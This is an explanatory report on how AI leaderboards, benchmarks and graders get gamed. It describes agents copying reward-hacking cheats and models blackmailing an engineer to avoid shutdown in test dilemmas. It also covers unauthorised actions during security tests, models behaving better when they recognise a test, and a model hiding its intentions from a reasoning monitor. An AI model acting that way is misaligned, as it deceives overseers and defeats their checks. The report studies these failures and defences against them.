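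Developers can still try many versions and keep the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million contests and found that a few companies could test models privately, under made-up names, and then choose which to release. In the three months leading up to its Llama 4 launch in 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including those on a separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 in the same period, and university laboratories had none.

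To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The ratings had margins of about 20 points in either direction, so neither gap necessarily reflects a lasting difference. The paper gives inconsistent simulation estimates of the gain from testing multiple versions, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

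With margins of error of about 20 points, the luckiest of 27 identical models would, by a rough calculation, be rated about 20 points too high on average. A larger gain would require real differences in how much voters like the versions. A developer could find a better-liked version by private testing, and it would keep its advantage after release, whether or not it was more useful.

Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The operators replied that private testing helps developers find the version people prefer, that any developer may submit several versions, and that they publish a rating only for a model the developer releases. They also disputed the simulations and some of the figures. Publishing only the released version's rating does not remove the effect of luck if votes from the private tests still count towards that rating.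 Using only new votes would remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of choosing a version that suits the voters.

Fresh questions don't prevent this because voters' tastes stay much the same. Voters may like confident answers, neat formatting or a friendly tone, whatever the question. White and colleagues suggest these tastes may explain why some of Google's models did better on Arena than on LiveBench, where a program checks each answer against a known solution. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in Arena that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one people could download. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their own policy.

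New questions also resemble old ones closely enough that training on the old ones helps models answer them. Developers whose models appear in more contests collect more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

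Singh and colleagues proposed limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time, and permanently publishing every version's rating. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists neither measure among its changes from late April to October 2026, but it does show the operators correcting other weaknesses. In May they began counting votes from ordinary chats that they had turned into contests. They found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so they adjusted the ratings for both biases.

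In September they repaired a measure of how well AI agents accept correction. It had counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could outscore one that made one mistake and didn't fix it. The new measure also gives credit for getting things right the first time. Such repairs improve accuracy, but they can also change an agent's score when the agent itself is the same.

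### What new questions cost

Some new test questions are easy to generate by computer. For one LiveBench task, White and colleagues add spelling mistakes to recent research abstracts, and a program can repeat this every month. Developers can write the same program and generate unlimited practice material. The new abstracts keep a model from memorising the answers, but its score may still mainly reflect practice at this task.

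Collecting tasks from real projects gives more variety but makes their quality harder to check. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. They trained an AI model to predict whether human reviewers would consider a task's tests fair, and it was right only 67% of the time. They acknowledge that some of the tasks may be impossible to solve from their descriptions.

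Human review takes a lot of work and can still miss many faults. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, making about 5,100 reviews in all for a benchmark that OpenAI used for 18 months. The later audit took more than 800 further reviews to find the faults they had missed. OpenAI now recommends having experts write questions from scratch, which can avoid material that models have already seen. It calls privately written tasks "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

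AI models are making some of this work cheaper. OpenAI's supervised agents found 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while engineers found 249, so the agents missed some faults but could still help check new questions before release. But better models also make tests too easy sooner. The first ARC-AGI was still unbeaten after five years. Scores on the second rose from noise level to 95.8% in 18 months, and scores on the third rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Even if no developer games a test, its makers may have less than a year before they need a harder one.

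Keeping questions private for longer reduces how often leaks force evaluators to replace them, but evaluators still have to replace them as models improve. An evaluator with a small budget could publish questions only when it retires them, and test a few older models on each new set. If those models score 5 points lower than on the old set, the new set is probably about 5 points harder. This works only if the models had not memorised the old questions, since a model that had would also score lower on a new set of equal difficulty.

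## Experiments on AI models trained on narrow or broad goals

Hidden and refreshed questions mainly guard against developers who prepare a model for a test. A model can also game a score by itself while it works. Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds two numbers, and the grader runs two tests. One checks that 1 + 2 gives 3, and the other, because of a typo, checks that 2 + 2 gives 5. Code that adds correctly fails the second test, but a model can pass both by writing code that adds normally except when the input is 2 and 2, when it returns 5. A model that can't solve a problem can also pass correct tests by writing code that just returns the expected answers.

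Models can learn such habits during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks many times and a grader scores each attempt. This training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any trick the grader did not detect.

Designers have far more control over a model than over a hospital manager or a borrower. The researchers in Kenya needed months of weekly payments to learn how people responded to different rewards. A developer can run the same model thousands of times with one sentence changed, go back to an earlier version if training goes wrong, or try to change its goals.

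### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents had to solve programming problems. Each problem usually had one faulty test, as in the example above. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. About 80% of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

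In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In another, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 4 of 68 cheated when they had neither that sentence nor teammates' work to look at. The sentence disclosed the scoring rule, and many agents then followed that rule instead of the instructions.

In most of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing which pieces had been accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat also made other models cheat more often. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.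 Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of the models may depend on the setting.

A rejected cheat still showed other agents how to pass the test, and many went on to cheat. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated.

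These agents could not pass honestly, which probably made the example more tempting than it would be on an ordinary task. Agents cheated in 14% of cases even when they had seen only honest teammates fail, but never when their record was empty.

Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent cut the cheating rate from 64% (54 of 84) to 21% (18 of 84). Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

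Cheating also carried over to new work. Given a second problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so most of the habit evidently came from the conversation. A designer can remove that part by starting a new agent, which is much easier than replacing a hospital's staff.

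Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem there was no cheating in 3,055 cases, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments did not test this recommendation, or whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

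### Grading by rubric

Tests can check code, but they can't check most medical advice. Developers often grade such answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, and have another AI model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is usually

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each w is the weight of a criterion and each s is 1 if the grader considers it met and 0 if not. An answer that meets criteria worth 6 of the 10 available points gets 0.6.

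Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. To see how much of the improvement was real, they had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers. For criteria the model had just begun to satisfy, they counted a credit as wrong only if all three judges rejected it.

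With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. A better grader therefore greatly reduced reward hacking but did not end it. The study did not compare rubrics with a single automatic check, so it can't show which is easier to game.

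Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to recommend rest and list the symptoms that need a doctor, a grader might give credit for only recommending rest, assume the answer implied the symptoms, or accept a general remark about seeing a doctor instead of the list.

The weak grader's scores did not show when to stop training. The model trained with that grader performed best at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while its reward in training kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the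 judges' scores peaked.

A more accurate grader doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

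The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% for being correct or leaving something out. If 9 points of a rubric reward content and 1 point penalises false statements, an extra paragraph that earns 2 points and contains a falsehood still raises the score. The trained model's answers did become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher has the same incentive to neglect whatever the test doesn't measure.

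Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per combination of grader and subject. Their judges were also AI models, which may share the graders' blind spots, although the judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

Several teams have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit, with methods that resemble ones used on people. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. Ederer and colleagues' workers balanced their efforts under a random rule because they disliked risk, but reinforcement learning broadly maximises average reward. If all criteria have equal weight, an answer that meets 6 of 10 still scores 0.6 on average when the grader uses a random half of them. Dropping criteria might therefore disrupt the learning of particular tricks, but it doesn't reduce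 their average reward or make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

*RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faults in the rubric before training starts, which is close to what Manheim calls pre-gaming. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a grader known biases, so they can identify when a model starts exploiting them and check whether a monitoring tool detects this.

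Designers could also drop the list and ask an AI reviewer for an overall judgement, as some universities now do with human assessors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports from experience that AI agents' accounts of their work sometimes persuade reviewers that the agents have achieved something they haven't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The article also reports more reasonable reviews of fairly simple work when the reviewer is told not to trust existing descriptions of it.

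### Training on dilemmas, advice and principles

Better grading removes opportunities for gaming. Developers have also tried to give models broader aims, so that the models behave well where nobody has written a criterion. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behaviour out of Anthropic's models. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models from which these were developed, all of which had finished their initial training before the dilemmas became public.

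The experiments show whether training aimed at a narrow test produces the broader quality that the test is meant to measure. Teachers and hospital regulators face the same question, even though the behavior in the experiments, blackmail in a story, isn't reward hacking.

The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of example conversations and measured the size of each set in tokens (words or pieces of words). The main test averaged results across three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

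| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only responses that avoided harm | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reasoned about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

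Thousands of examples of good behaviour in almost the same situations had little effect on their own. Training worked better with responses from a model given extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules. The researchers removed those instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 learned from the reasoning without the instructions that had prompted it.

In the advice set, the user has the ethical problem and the model only helps them think it through. Claude drafted the conversations and then rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without that final rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, so changing the subject was not enough, and the quality of the advice accounted for most of the effect.

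Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the test dilemmas. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the test but did not reduce it in the audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audits. Kentucky's school tests had shown a similar gap between improvement on the test and improvement elsewhere.

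Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Another set of experiments began earlier in training. The researchers gave a base model documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI characters who behave well, then trained it on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a model the size of Haiku, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

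Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered models using tools on their own. In unfamiliar situations, a model may fall back on what it has read about AI, including science fiction. In one version of the test, Sonnet 4 did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

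They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. A developer who teaches a model good principles and then rewards its code for passing a faulty test is still training it to cheat.

### How far the training carries over

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This training is meant to make models behave as people intend, but Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

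The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many training sets, highlighted those that carried over best, and worked mostly with older models. Training on their first set of dilemmas cut harmful choices only from 22% to 15%, which may be closer to the usual result.

Newer models have also misbehaved outside fiction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests for which the company had turned off some safeguards. Anthropic partly blamed its own security practices, but also the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, the kind of behaviour that broad principles are supposed to prevent.

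Other experiments have had different results on how much documents affect a model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their principles, then gave them identical training on how to behave. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI led to similar results in realistic conversations and agent tasks. When documents about badly behaved AI did have an effect, it tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, and it describes its results as early, so they don't refute Anthropic's.

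Improvements from training on narrow tests sometimes carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, such as deception. The agents worked on several public safety benchmarks at once, and their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the researchers had held back and in audits lasting several exchanges. Using several tests may have made it harder to raise scores with a trick that worked on only one, as Campbell had hoped multiple indicators would.

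A designer who only removes visibly bad examples from training data can leave the source of the misbehaviour in place. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini picked up from examples written by another model, including blackmail in a fictional dilemma. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different model write the responses did.

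### Models that recognise a test

A held-out test keeps a model from learning the questions in advance, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Invented dilemmas often look artificial because the emails contain a convenient secret and the model has no ordinary work to do. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves outside tests, even if the questions never leak.

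Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluator will then measure a rate of 1%. Adding ten thousand new secret questions would make that figure more precise but no closer to 5%. English hospitals created a similar error when they brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waiting times.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by a researcher in the field, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests but had become much better at realising when it was being tested. That makes the score harder to interpret. Training on artificial dilemmas may make the problem worse by teaching a model what such tests look like. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, warns that this kind of training quietly makes the tests less informative.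 Opus 4.5 also scored 0% on the dilemmas without having trained on them, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee how it will behave in other situations.

Researchers can change a model's internal activity to check whether its good score depends on recognising that it is being tested. The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is the work of Lindsey's team, which steered Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. If a model behaves worse after such steering, its good score probably depended partly on recognition. But the steering may have side effects, so researchers also need to check how the model behaves when they disturb it in unrelated ways.

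An easier method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this misses cases where the model recognizes a test without writing that down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings make a low count weaker evidence that a model didn't recognize the test.

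Developers can also spoil such a check by rewarding models for passing it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and co-authors used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to catch reward hacking. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on that reward, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.
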